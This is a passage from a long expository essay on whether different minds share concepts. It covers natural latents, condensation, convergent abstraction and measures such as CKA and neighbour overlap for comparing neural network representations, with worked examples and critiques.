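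They had conjectured that wherever there is a stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one with comparable errors. This would be useful because stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to look for in data. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), researchers can search for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two, and then calculate what the variables have in common. The proof in that post contained an invalid step that its authors could not repair. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes another failed attempt, along with numerical evidence that the conjecture is true. *Redux* gave a new proof in August 2026. A commenter there pointed out that the proof limits the sum of the errors, and that no similar guarantee is available if the deterministic latent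 has to mediate exactly as well as the stochastic one.

### The iris test

Wentworth and Lorell included a small test on real data in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. Lorell fitted a *Gaussian mixture model* twice to a standard dataset that gives the length and width of the sepals and petals of about 150 irises. The model assumes that the flowers belong to a few groups and that each measurement follows a bell curve within each group, and it infers which group each flower probably belongs to. The group label is the latent variable, and the four measurements are the parts. The two runs, which stand for Alice and Bob, differed only in their starting conditions.

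The redundancy error is the amount of information about the label that is lost when one measurement is left out:

| Measurement left out | Alice's error (bits) | Bob's error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.0211 | 0.034 |
| Sepal width | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Petal length | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Petal width | 0.089 | 0.177 |
| Reported total | 0.168 | 0.246 |

Even with all four measurements, the label remained uncertain by an average of 0.099 bits in each run. The bound adds one learner's redundancy errors to this uncertainty for both learners:

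- Alice's label given Bob's: 0.168 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.366 bits
- Bob's label given Alice's: 0.246 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.444 bits

The measured disagreement was 0.222 bits in each direction. Each label contained about 1.57 bits of information, close to the maximum for three groups, so knowing one run's label removed about 86% of the uncertainty about the other's.

The bounds do not strictly apply here, because the two runs predicted slightly different distributions of new flowers and Wentworth and Lorell did not know how to allow for that. The mediation error was zero only because the model treats the measurements as independent within each group. In real irises, flowers within a group that have longer petals may also have wider ones.

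More importantly, Alice and Bob used the same algorithm on the same measurements of the same flowers, so we would expect them to agree fairly well even without the theorem. The test shows how to calculate a bound and that the bound can be small enough to be informative, but it is weak evidence of how well learners of different designs would agree. A harder test would give Alice and Bob different algorithms and different random samples of flowers. Wentworth and Lorell mention both options, and the theory allows for them.

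### From flowers to teacups

A group label is far too simple to be the meaning of most words. Wentworth and Lorell therefore sketched a second model for solid objects that keep their shape, such as teacups. They imagine a simulation that records the position and orientation of every particle in a teacup at every moment. A learner can compress this record into two latent variables:

- **Geometry** is the arrangement of the particles relative to one another. It stays the same over time, so a learner can recover it from the state of the cup at any moment. If the cup moves around unpredictably for long enough, its geometry is also the only thing about its early state that helps to predict its much later state. Geometry is therefore a natural latent over moments in time.
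- **Trajectory** is the path that the cup takes. Because the cup is rigid, the path of one particle reveals the path of the whole cup, and someone who knows the path of the whole cup can calculate that of each particle. Trajectory is therefore a natural latent over particles, at least for someone who already knows the geometry.

A cup's geometry and trajectory describe that particular cup, whereas "teacup" refers to a category. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a learner who has encountered many objects will notice that their geometries form clusters, and that their trajectories do too. Nouns for rigid objects, such as "teacup", would name clusters of geometries, and verbs, such as "free fall", would name clusters of trajectories.

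The sketch explains why a shape might be worth having a concept of, but it is much weaker on why different learners would sort shapes into the same categories. To form clusters, a learner has to compare shapes by some set of features, and Wentworth and Lorell do not say what these are. A learner that compared objects by how much they hold might put teacups with eggcups, while one that looked for handles might put them with jugs. The model also treats everything in a scene as one large object with a single geometry, so it needs a way to separate a cup from its saucer. It does not account for adjectives, or for nouns for things that change shape, such as cows.

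### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the parts in question. No two real learners' predictions match exactly, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that a seemingly small difference can matter a great deal. In its example, a device takes in a million random bits and outputs another million. Alice is almost certain the output is a copy of the input, and Bob is almost certain it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

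Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by a standard measure called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, since 50 bits of evidence would be enough to persuade either of them of the other's view. But Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while Bob's is empty. Both latents satisfy the two conditions almost perfectly, and Bob's mediation error is about a billionth of a bit. A small divergence between predictions therefore does not guarantee similar natural latents.

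Several commenters doubted that this was a serious problem. Alice and Bob believe very different things about the device, so perhaps they should have different concepts. Two networks trained on slightly different datasets, or a person and a network, would probably not differ in this way. One commenter compared the example to a short paper that settles a dispute between two theories of the brain. Such a paper might contain little information but completely change how its readers think. Another suggested that a realistic learner would use separate latent variables for the two theories rather than look for one to cover both.

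These replies suggest that the divergence may be the wrong measure of whether two learners nearly agree, but they don't provide a better one. The post partly fixes the problem by constructing natural latents through random resampling of each part given the others. With this construction, Alice and Bob still disagree about which value their latent variable is likely to have, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the device. A later addition to the post extends this to other cases, with a bound that loosens as the number of parts grows.

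A related result concerns a learner that applies one concept in several settings. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) starts from the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car. It shows that if a latent variable remains natural when the proportions of the settings change, it is natural in each setting separately.

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts. They can describe each part however they like, because the theorem only concerns the information in it, but moving the boundaries can change which latent variables are natural. Wentworth is willing to assume that different minds will agree about what is near what in space and time, which lets him use locations and moments as the parts. This is plausible for learners that move around in the physical world, but less obvious for a network that learns only from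 text, whose inputs have an order but no location.

For categories such as "teacup", two learners must also agree on features. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this probably requires a further argument that the learners share those features, then similar arguments for the concepts underlying them, down to space and time. No one has worked out these arguments for an everyday category.

The 2025 version of the theory relaxes some of these requirements. In the iris test, both learners' latent variables had to satisfy both conditions, but now Bob's only has to mediate, which means accounting for the whole relation between two parts of the world, at least approximately. The learners must make the same predictions about those two parts and agree on where one ends and the other begins, but they may disagree about everything else.

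A natural latent must also exist. An exact one exists only if the two parts are independent apart from some strict constraint, such as two chunks of gas having to be at the same temperature. Many related things don't meet this condition. The heights of two sisters are correlated, and their parents' genes and shared childhood help to explain why. But nobody could work out those causes from one sister's height, so they are not redundant, and the theorem does not guarantee that two learners would explain the sisters' heights in the same way.

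### Different senses and different goals

The theorem does not mention goals, and critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that goals are one of the main reasons why learners share concepts. On their view, when two learners have the same concepts, this is mostly because the learners are similar, not because of how the world is. They argue that agreement depends on the following similarities:

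- **Senses.** A learner with a colour camera could form the concept "blue", but an identical learner with a black-and-white camera could not.
- **Experience.** Learners need to have encountered similar things, as Wentworth accepts in the case of snow.
- **Limits on memory and computing power.** A learner with enough memory could store the right response to every possible situation, and would not need to group situations at all.
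- **Goals.** Bees distinguish between dances that tell them where to find nectar. People learned to do so only after years of deliberate study.

To isolate the effect of goals, the critics imagine a game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white at random. Players can change the colour of any square. One player gets points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, and another for white squares around the edge and black ones in the middle. Both see the same grid and have the same limited memory, but the first would form the concept "top half" and the second "middle". The critics say that if the hypothesis applies only to learners that are alike in all these respects, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical learners have identical concepts.

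Defenders reply that narrow or weak learners use only some of the natural abstractions, while a general-purpose mind can pick up any of them as required. Such a mind could in principle do without them, but would need vastly more computing power or data. Differences in the senses may also matter less than they seem. Deafblind people can learn to understand speech by touch, and physicists study many things that no one can sense directly. One defender suggested putting both players on the same grid, where each would have to predict the other and so would need both "top half" and "middle".

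The reply about the shared grid works only because each player becomes part of the other's environment. It does not show that the grid itself makes either concept natural, and natural latents support the critics on this point. The squares start out with random, independent colours, so a latent variable has no relation between them to explain, and the only natural latent is an empty one. "Top half" comes entirely from the scoring rule. The two cameras do not contradict the theorem either, since the learners do not make the same predictions about colour. But if many human concepts are like "top half", the theorem will not apply to them even if it is sound.

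Whether this makes the hypothesis trivial depends on how similar the learners have to be. One suggestion is to measure how much a learner's concepts change as its goals change. If only a very large or contrived change in goals produces different concepts, the concepts are natural in a useful sense. The game shows that a simple change can be enough in a world with no structure of its own, but it doesn't show how common this is in worlds with more structure.

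### Condensation

Natural latents also treat everything that the parts have in common as a single variable. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, instead describes how a learner might organise its knowledge into many separate concepts, and when two learners would organise it alike. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the idea with an information desk where visitors may ask several questions at once. The clerks keep answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. For each visitor, a clerk has to fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible.

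Suppose there are two neighbouring farms with the same weather, wet or dry. Each farm also has a gate, which may be open or closed. All three facts are independent and each takes one bit to record. One question asks about the weather and the first farm's gate, and the other asks about the weather and the second farm's gate. The clerks could organise the information in several ways:

| Notebooks | First question | Second question | Both questions |
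|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| One notebook for each question | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| One for the weather and one for each gate | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Least possible | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |

Only separate notebooks for the weather and the two gates achieve the minimum every time. Eisenstat calls this a *perfect condensation*. Ordinary compression only shortens the whole record, so it gives no reason to prefer this arrangement to a single notebook. In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski describes the advantage as local relevance, which means a learner can answer a typical question from a small part of what it knows.

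Each notebook corresponds to a latent variable. Eisenstat proved that if two learners both have perfect condensations of the same questions, their latent variables match in a particular sense. Any latent variable of one learner can be combined with that learner's more general ones, which apply to all the same questions and to others. The other learner can calculate this combination from its own corresponding variables, and vice versa. A looser version of the theorem covers condensations that are not quite perfect.

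In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) showed that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. In the farm example, the weather is a natural latent because either answer reveals it and the answers are otherwise independent. A condensation also includes the gates, which a natural latent leaves out because they are specific to one answer. Gillen and Chiang also describe 36 points that fall into four clusters of similar shape, which in turn form two groups. A model with separate latent variables for the groups, the clusters and the common shape scores well on most sets of points. A model that puts everything into one large latent variable scores well only when the question is about all the points at once.

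Perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately. Suppose someone flips two fair coins and a lamp lights up if they match. Any two of the three facts (how each coin landed and whether the lamp is lit) determine the third, so together they contain only two bits. Yet knowing just one of them doesn't help you guess either of the others. If the clerks keep a separate notebook for each fact, they must read three bits to answer a visitor who asks about everything, when two would be enough. If they leave out the lamp's notebook and work out the answer from the coins, they must read two bits to answer a question about the lamp alone, when one should be enough.

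Demski raises other limitations. The theory counts the effort of retrieving information but not of computing with it, and its results depend on visitors asking several questions at once, which is hard to justify as a description of thinking. The notebooks are also organized to answer a fixed list of questions. Two learners with different interests would start with different lists, so condensation does not remove the critics' objection about goals.

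In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) proposes a more practical standard, *almost perfect condensation*. In his example, a collection of dice have unknown biases, and each observation is the total from rolling two of them. If every die contributes to enough observations and the pairs are mixed evenly, the biases of the individual dice form an almost perfect condensation. Two such condensations should match one to one if their latent variables also apply to clearly different sets of observations. Without that condition, each of one learner's latent variables should still follow from a small number of the other's. Eisenstat describes these results informally and calls the example somewhat artificial.

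Ordinary scenes are harder. A learner looking at a tree might have one latent variable for the position of the whole tree and another for the shape of a branch. If the tree is much larger than the branch, the learner can work out the tree's position without seeing the branch, so the two variables are easy to separate. If the branch makes up a large part of the tree, it is unclear which variable some of the information belongs to.

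Eisenstat finds a similar difficulty in a *random walk*, a path in which each step goes up or down at random. A learner can summarise the path by recording its height at a few moments, and then at more moments in between. Another learner could choose different moments and do equally well. Each could estimate the other's records from a few of its own, but the two would have no record in common.

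## Which words another kind of mind would share

To work out which everyday words another kind of mind would share, a researcher can take words one at a time and ask what a mind would need in order to have each concept. This is more direct than starting from the theorems on natural latents and condensation, which don't identify the everyday words that would meet their conditions.

Steven Byrnes's list of examples under *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* is a good starting point. If he is right that only the human brain's learning algorithm defines human latent variables, researchers would have to describe the brain before its concepts, and there would be little reason to expect a machine with a different learning algorithm to share them.

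### Words that depend on a view

Byrnes argued that visual words such as "edge", "jagged" and "dappled" depend on how the brain processes images. He thinks the structure of the visual cortex makes people separate edges from textures, and that standard image networks do not separate them this way. Wentworth replied that he remembered features like "edge" and "dappled" being among the first that researchers found when they began looking inside image networks, around 2016. He concluded that these concepts might require visual data but did not require a human brain.

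Both could be right, because a network can detect sharp changes in brightness without treating a zebra's outline and its stripes as different kinds of thing. Most learners that see could probably learn "edge" in the sense of a sharp change in brightness, while the contrast between edges and textures may be more specific to people. The edge of a table is different again, since someone can find it by touch.

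According to Byrnes, "behind" implies a person looking at a scene from a particular position. Wentworth thought it was like "edge" but more abstract, so learning it might also require a certain kind of data but probably not a certain learning algorithm. We can define "behind" without mentioning brains. A cat is behind a tree, for some viewer, if the tree is between the viewer and the cat. A learner with cameras all around a garden could work this out for any visitor, although the learner itself might have little use for the concept.

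Byrnes argued that things are "salient" only to someone with a spotlight of attention. Wentworth guessed that one could describe such a spotlight without describing most of the human learning algorithm. In another participant's sketch of how to do this, a learner ranks things by how far they are from the natural zero of a quantity such as size. If most things are close to zero and a few are very far away, those few deserve attention.

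A reply described someone who was traumatized by a squirrel and now notices squirrels when nobody else does. The participant answered that the quantity here is the chance of an attack. That chance has a correct value, which a superintelligence would estimate better. But people also care about squirrel attacks, and a much more powerful being might not. So two minds could share the concept "salient" and disagree about what is salient.

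No one has derived this account of salience from the theory of natural latents. A commenter complained that the theory has no way to compare magnitudes across different kinds of thing, so a learner might discover many minor regularities before the important ones. Wentworth called this an open problem and said one of his approaches had failed several times.

### Words that depend on values, analogy or conversation

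Wentworth conceded more about words that involve values. Byrnes had argued that "contaminate" implies a creature with preferences, and Wentworth accepted this for the word's connotations. Petrol can contaminate drinking water, and water can contaminate the petrol in a fuel tank. Both cases mix the same two liquids, and we call one the contaminant because someone wanted to use the other.

However, these preferences need not be human. Any animal or machine that needed a pure supply of something could use the concept "contaminate", even if it disagreed with us about what counts as pure. So the word is evidence against the idea that every concept comes from the world alone, but the concept may still have a description simpler than the human brain.

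Byrnes, citing Hofstadter, noted that "much", in phrases such as "too much", tends to imply a background of norms and propriety. Wentworth accepted this example too. A machine could register too much water in a boiler if it had a goal that set the limit, but to register "too much" perfume at a funeral, it would need to know what other people consider proper.

Byrnes included "I'm feeling down" because it relies on a spatial analogy between mood and height. Wentworth grouped it with the value-laden words. Both classifications are plausible, because a mind that shared the phrase's meaning would need moods, or at least a model of someone else's, and would have to connect low moods with low positions.

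Byrnes gave "climbing the corporate ladder" and the insult "butterfingers" as examples of more elaborate analogies. Wentworth agreed that analogies are a large part of everyday language and that analogy seems central to the human learning algorithm. This was probably his most important concession, because almost any word for a physical action can acquire a figurative use. "Climb", for example, may be widely shared when it refers to a tree but much less so when it refers to a career.

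Byrnes's last examples were the conjunctions "and" and "but", which he argued describe patterns in how a listener processes a stream of words from moment to moment. Wentworth agreed that their meanings are fairly specific to the structure of human language, but said he cared about the meanings of whole sentences that contain them. Focusing on whole sentences works well for "and" in its logical sense, which only requires both statements to be true. It works less well for "but". "The horse is small but strong" is true in the same circumstances as "the horse is small and strong", but it also tells the listener that the second fact might be unexpected.

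Wentworth added that an alien mind might form our value-laden concepts to predict us. He didn't consider this much of an answer to Byrnes, because the alien would probably have to model a large part of the human learning algorithm to do so. But it does mean that a mind can have a concept either for its own purposes or as part of its model of someone else, which is how people understand the dances of bees.

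The examples support a weaker claim than Byrnes's original one. Every word on his list depends on something besides the thing it describes, but that something can be a viewpoint, a limit on attention or a preference, all of which are far simpler to specify than a brain. His original claim is most plausible for figurative language and words tied to human norms, for which nobody in the discussion offered a shorter description.

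### Predicting alone

The commenter who linked objective descriptions of the world to the need to communicate thought that the dependence on viewpoint goes far beyond words like "behind". The argument concerns *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and favours the shorter ones. It runs as follows:

1. Alice and Bob both use this method in the same room. They look at the same objects from different angles, so they receive different images.
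2. Each is trying to predict their own images, so each looks for a model of what they themselves will see.
3. With luck, each model will have two parts: a third-person description of the room, and a rule that identifies the observer and converts the description into what that observer sees. Alice and Bob could then try to match their descriptions of the room.
4. We expect this outcome because we think of the third-person description as the true one and of the method as clever. But Solomonoff induction has no need to communicate, so it may have no reason to prefer such a description.

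A solitary predictor might therefore organise everything in first-person terms, and its concepts would be hard to match with anyone else's. Wentworth said he had not thought of this before, and tentatively replied that even these ideal predictors might make little use of untranslatable concepts in a realistic environment.

The argument probably underestimates how useful a third-person description is to a learner that never talks to anyone. Someone who walks around a teacup sees a different image at every step. The cup's shape and the viewer's changing position explain all these images far more briefly than a separate rule for each. A learner that moves around therefore has a reason to separate the cup from its own view of it. A learner that sees only through a camera fixed to a wall has much less reason to, because it sees only one side of the cup.

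Communication could still explain why people settle on particular third-person terms, and why they have such terms for things that can't be viewed from different sides, such as debts. We can't learn from language models what a solitary predictor would do, because these models are trained on text in which people have already described the world in terms others can understand.

### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

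*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, from May 2026, is mainly about such dependences. It proposes that different learners arrive at the same concept when they face similar pressures and learn in similar environments. The idea is modelled on *convergent evolution*, in which organisms with different origins develop similar features. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors, but both needed to swim fast without wasting energy, and they ended up with much the same shape. That shape also depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses also hunt in water, but they have no spine and look quite different.

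Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) had used the same animals in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*. They stressed that convergence always depends on some earlier condition, such as the spine, and that this condition is often hard to identify. They also warned against inferring convergence just because a feature is widespread. Many animals have hooves, but Kulveit and Hadshar attribute this to a common ancestor. Visual organs are much better evidence of convergence, because they may have evolved independently hundreds of times.

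People may share concepts because of other things they have in common, and so may two networks with the same design and training photographs. Learners would count as reaching a concept independently only if they differed in the respects that might explain their agreement. Kulveit and Hadshar note that the natural abstraction hypothesis also relies on convergence, and that the conditions necessary for convergence may not hold for advanced AI.

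The 2026 post identifies compression as one of the most general pressures on learners, because computation always has a cost. Arithmetic is a good example. A learner that knows that 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't have to learn it separately for apples, sheep and coins. What is worth compressing then depends on the learner's environment, which two learners can share to different degrees:

- **Physics.** Every learner in our universe encounters objects that persist, causes and effects, and the same spatial structure. The post's author would expect aliens to discover arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects on this basis alone.
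- **Scale.** People mostly deal with things that measure about a metre, last about a second or weigh about a kilogram. Aliens who lived at similar scales and in similar environments should also have categories resembling liquids, containers, paths, tools, obstacles and markets.
- **Senses.** Learners that rely mainly on vision form different concepts from those that rely on sonar or smell.
- **Human data.** Aliens who studied Earth or learned from human data should also come to share concepts such as "apple", "chair", "money", "smile" and "promise".

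Some of these placements are debatable. An insect that walks on water lives under the same physics as we do but might not group water with milk and oil as things that pour, which supports the point about scale. But the concept of a market depends on more than a similar scale, because markets require many individuals who want different things and can trade them. A solitary alien the size of a person would have no use for the concept.

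The author also describes neural networks as alien minds that are already here, and notes that networks trained on raw photographs do learn the concept of an apple. But those photographs are still human data, and the author considers the match incomplete, since tiny changes to a picture of an apple can make a network classify it as a toaster when people still see an apple.

The author also suggests that higher-level concepts probably require certain lower-level ones, much as the shape of a shark requires a spine. Byrnes's examples fit this idea. Someone who has never encountered ladders or companies could not understand "climbing the corporate ladder", however good they were at analogies. The author also treats metaphor as a form of compression, because storing a likeness between two things takes less memory than building a second model. If so, other learners with limited memory might use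 analogies too, though not necessarily ours.

### Is it a different hypothesis?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is partly a claim about the world. Wentworth supported this claim in his slides for the Topos Institute by pointing out that science could not work as it does unless compact summaries were often available. Under the convergent abstraction hypothesis, learners still converge, but the structure of the world need not be the main reason. Similar pressures on the learners could also explain it. On this view, natural latents explain one important source of convergence, but they are not enough to determine which concepts a particular learner will use, or whether it would keep them if its architecture or goals changed.

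Several readers found the distinction unclear. One asked how concepts that reflect the world differ from concepts that learners under similar pressures all come to use. Another, in a reply under *Convergent abstraction hypothesis*, argued that the evolution of wings and the physics of flight are two sides of the same phenomenon, since wings would not have evolved if physics did not allow flight.

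The reply about wings is right that learners can converge only on concepts that the world allows. But the two hypotheses can still lead to different conclusions. In the game with randomly coloured squares, any number of players with the same scoring rule would form the concept "top half", although nothing about the squares makes the top half a unit, so their concept is convergent but not natural. Conversely, the temperature of a gas is a natural latent even if most minds never think about gases.

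The reader who asked for a clearer distinction also wanted to count only the pressures that practically all learners share, which are to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently. If agreement required anything more, the hypothesis would lose the strength this reader valued. This restriction is reasonable for anyone who wants guarantees about unfamiliar minds, but few words would probably meet it. "Three" might, but "contaminate" would not, because it depends on wanting something, and a learner can predict well without wanting anything. The author is more interested in identifying the words that only learners with more in common would share, partly out of concern that "good" may be one of them.

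The same reader expected learners with different senses to agree on many concepts anyway. This seems wrong for "dappled" but right for "container", since a hand, a camera and a bat's sonar could each detect that a cup is hollow.

A further disagreement was about how to measure similarity. Colours that are close together when described by their amounts of red, green and blue are often not close when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Whether some colours form a group therefore depends on how a learner measures similarity, and Wentworth and Lorell left the same gap in their account of teacups. One commenter argued that natural abstractions require a measure that is objectively better for prediction, but convergent abstractions only require that learners happen to use similar measures.

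Another participant replied that research on natural abstractions avoids this problem by using information theory, which does not depend on distances. The participant illustrated this by generating dots from two groups and then smoothly distorting the picture until no clusters were visible. The simplest rule for the dots was still that each came from one of two sources, so a learner could in principle recover the groups. The commenter had objected that nobody had shown this to work in general. The example also relies on a distortion that preserves all the information, and if a learner's senses discard the difference between two groups, a better method of analysis won't recover it.

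The environment may matter as much as the learner. One reader expected AI systems trained on chess to share many concepts, because chess is a small and specific world. In a strategy game such as *Age of Empires*, where players can combine the elements in many ways, what a system learns may depend more on what it learned first. Another reader proposed training one learner on another's answers, then checking whether both give the same answers to new examples. This test would work for either kind of game. Many rules fit any limited set of answers, so continued agreement would suggest that both learners favour the same few rules.

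### Sorting words by what they need

These arguments suggest a way to test what a concept depends on. We fix the sense of a word, imagine a capable mind, and remove its eyes, viewpoint, preferences, company, and contact with people, one at a time. If the mind would still have a use for the concept, the concept does not depend on what we removed. For example, a mind without eyes could still worry that water is contaminated, but a mind without preferences would have no use for "contaminated" and would only need the concept "mix".

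The table applies this procedure to some of the words above. It covers minds that form a concept for their own use, because a system that learns from human text has a reason to learn all these words to predict what people write. The placings are untested judgements based on the arguments in this section. Those for "salient" and "too much" are the least certain, because they depend on how much of each term's meaning one includes.

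| Word and sense | What a mind would need | Minds that would probably share it |
|---|---|---|
| "Three", the number | Separate things to count and a reason to save memory | Almost any capable learner in our universe |
| "Container", something that holds other things | Experience of objects and liquids at roughly our scale, and a sense that detects shape | Many animals, robots and aliens of similar size |
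| "Edge", a sharp change in brightness | Visual data | Most learners that see |
| "Behind", on the far side of something | A position from which objects block its view | Most learners that observe from one place at a time |
| "Apple", the fruit | Experience of apples, directly or through human data | Learners on Earth that encounter apples often enough |
| "Salient", standing out | More information than it can attend to at once | Most learners with limited attention, though they would notice different things |
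| "Contaminate", make impure | A preference for keeping some substances pure | Creatures and machines with needs, including non-human ones |
| "Too much", more than is proper | Norms that it shares with others | Social creatures with similar norms |
| "But", joining two contrasting facts | A listener whose expectations it keeps track of | Users of a language much like ours |
| "Down", sad | Moods, and an association between mood and height | People, and perhaps creatures with similar bodies and moods |
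| "Climb", get promoted | Concepts of climbing and rank, and a habit of making analogies between them | People in societies with ranked jobs |

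## Testing whether trained networks agree with each other

Researchers can examine neural networks, unlike the aliens and solitary minds in the table above. They can train networks with different designs and data, then compare what happens inside them.

### How to compare two networks

Each layer of a network represents a photograph as a list of numbers, one for each unit. Researchers compare two networks by running the same items through both and checking whether items with similar lists in one also have similar lists in the other. They can't compare the two networks' lists number by number, because the seventh unit in one network has no special connection with the seventh unit in the other, and one list may be longer. To compare an image network with a language model, they use captioned photographs and treat each photograph and its caption as one item.

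*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* measures how many neighbours an item has in common in the two networks. Suppose there are *n* items. For item *i*, let *Aᵢ* be the *k* items closest to it in the first network and *Bᵢ* the *k* closest in the second. The score is the average proportion of neighbours that appear in both sets:

overlap = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ |*Aᵢ* ∩ *Bᵢ*| / *k*

In this invented example, *n* = 5 and *k* = 2, and each network places the items along a line. Real networks place items in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

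| Item | Position in image network | Position in language model | Two nearest in image network | Two nearest in language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0 | 0 | horse, sheep | sheep, horse | 2 |
| Horse | 1 | 4 | cow, sheep | cart, sheep | 1 |
| Sheep | 3 | 1 | horse, cow | cow, horse | 2 |
| Cart | 7 | 6 | tractor, sheep | horse, tractor | 1 |
| Tractor | 8 | 9 | cart, sheep | cart, horse | 1 |

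Seven of the ten neighbours match, so the overlap is 0.7. The main difference is that the language model places the horse near the cart, perhaps because people often write about the two together.

The score of 0.7 in this example is no evidence that the networks agree, because each item has only four possible neighbours. Two random choices of two neighbours would share half of them on average, so the score expected by chance is 0.5. In general, it is *k*/(*n* − 1). Of the 120 ways to match the five pictures with the five words, 24 give a score of 0.7 or more.

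*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses the similarity of every pair of items, not just close neighbours. Researchers first subtract the average list of numbers from each item's list. They then multiply two items' lists together, number by number, and add up the results. This gives a similarity *Kᵢⱼ* for items *i* and *j* in the first network and *Lᵢⱼ* in the second. The score is:

CKA = Σ *KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ* / √(Σ *Kᵢⱼ*² × Σ *Lᵢⱼ*²)

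It equals 1 when the similarities in one network are proportional to those in the other. In the example it is 0.74, compared with an average of 0.25 over all 120 ways of matching pictures with words.

Neighbour overlap ignores the order of the neighbours and all the distances. We could move the cart and the tractor a hundred places further from the animals in the image network without changing the overlap. CKA includes the distances, but large differences between groups dominate it, so it can be high even if the networks differ in which animals they place closest together.

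Both measures also ignore rotation. If the second learner's mixtures in the earlier gear example are a rotation of speed and temperature, both measures give a perfect score of 1, even though the learners share no individual quantity. A high score is therefore evidence that two learners share information, but not that their individual concepts match.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Interest in these measures grew after *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and according to the hypothesis, networks recover the world that casts them. The hypothesis resembles the convergence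 part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it also predicts that networks should agree more as they become larger and more capable.

Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect trained networks to agree with each other. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so fewer are suitable for a network that does more tasks. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend to favour simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

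They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of separate events, in which every possible photograph or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. A network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under some further conditions, the best such network makes the similarity of observations *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to their *pointwise mutual information*:

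log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

This number is high for things that occur together more often than chance would predict. Because photographs and sentences correspond to the same events, photographs occur together with the same probabilities as the corresponding sentences, and an image network and a language model would therefore learn the same similarities. The argument fails if observations lose information, as real ones do. For example, the caption "A cow in a field" fits millions of photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and found that image networks and language models agreed more when the captions were more detailed.

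"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 image networks on 1,000 photographs of places. Two networks agreed more the more often they placed the same ten photographs closest to a given one. Networks that did well on a range of other visual tasks agreed more with each other than networks that did badly. However, some of the 78 had learned from artificial images, so the networks that did well may have agreed partly because their training data were similar.

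Huh and colleagues' best-known experiment compared image networks with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each pair of networks, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Better language models agreed more with the image networks, but the overlap reached only 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared, on average, at most 1.6 of their ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.1 of a neighbour, so the agreement was above chance but small. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a major difference between the networks.

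### Agreement by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger networks can score higher without agreeing more. One is width, the number of units in a layer. If two unrelated networks have *d* units per layer and are compared on *n* items, their CKA is roughly proportional to *d*/*n*, so it rises with width unless researchers also use more items. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level does not depend on width.

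The other is depth. Two 30-layer networks have 900 pairs of layers between them, and the highest of 900 chance scores will be well above their average. Researchers who report only the best pair will therefore tend to find more agreement between deeper networks.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images and repeated the entire calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold *τ* that at most 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If the original score *s* is above the threshold, the corrected score is:

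(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

Otherwise it is zero. In the five-item example, eight of the 120 arrangements score 0.9 and none scores higher, so the threshold is 0.9 and the corrected score is zero.

They applied this method to 204 pairs of an image network and a language model, using the same number of Wikipedia images as the original study. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, under which networks converge only on which things are near each other.

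The effect of width may not be entirely spurious. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) argue in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that wider networks have more room to keep different attributes apart, which could make their representations more alike. Shuffling can still show how high a score would be by chance, so the correction remains useful but needs careful interpretation.

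### Too few items

Correcting for chance does not help if the items are too different from one another to test fine distinctions. If a set of 1,024 photographs contains only a few cars, any two networks that recognise cars will give a car the same neighbours. In a larger set, the image network might match it to a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model might match it to a caption about the same make of car. The two networks would then give the car different neighbours, even though both matches are good.

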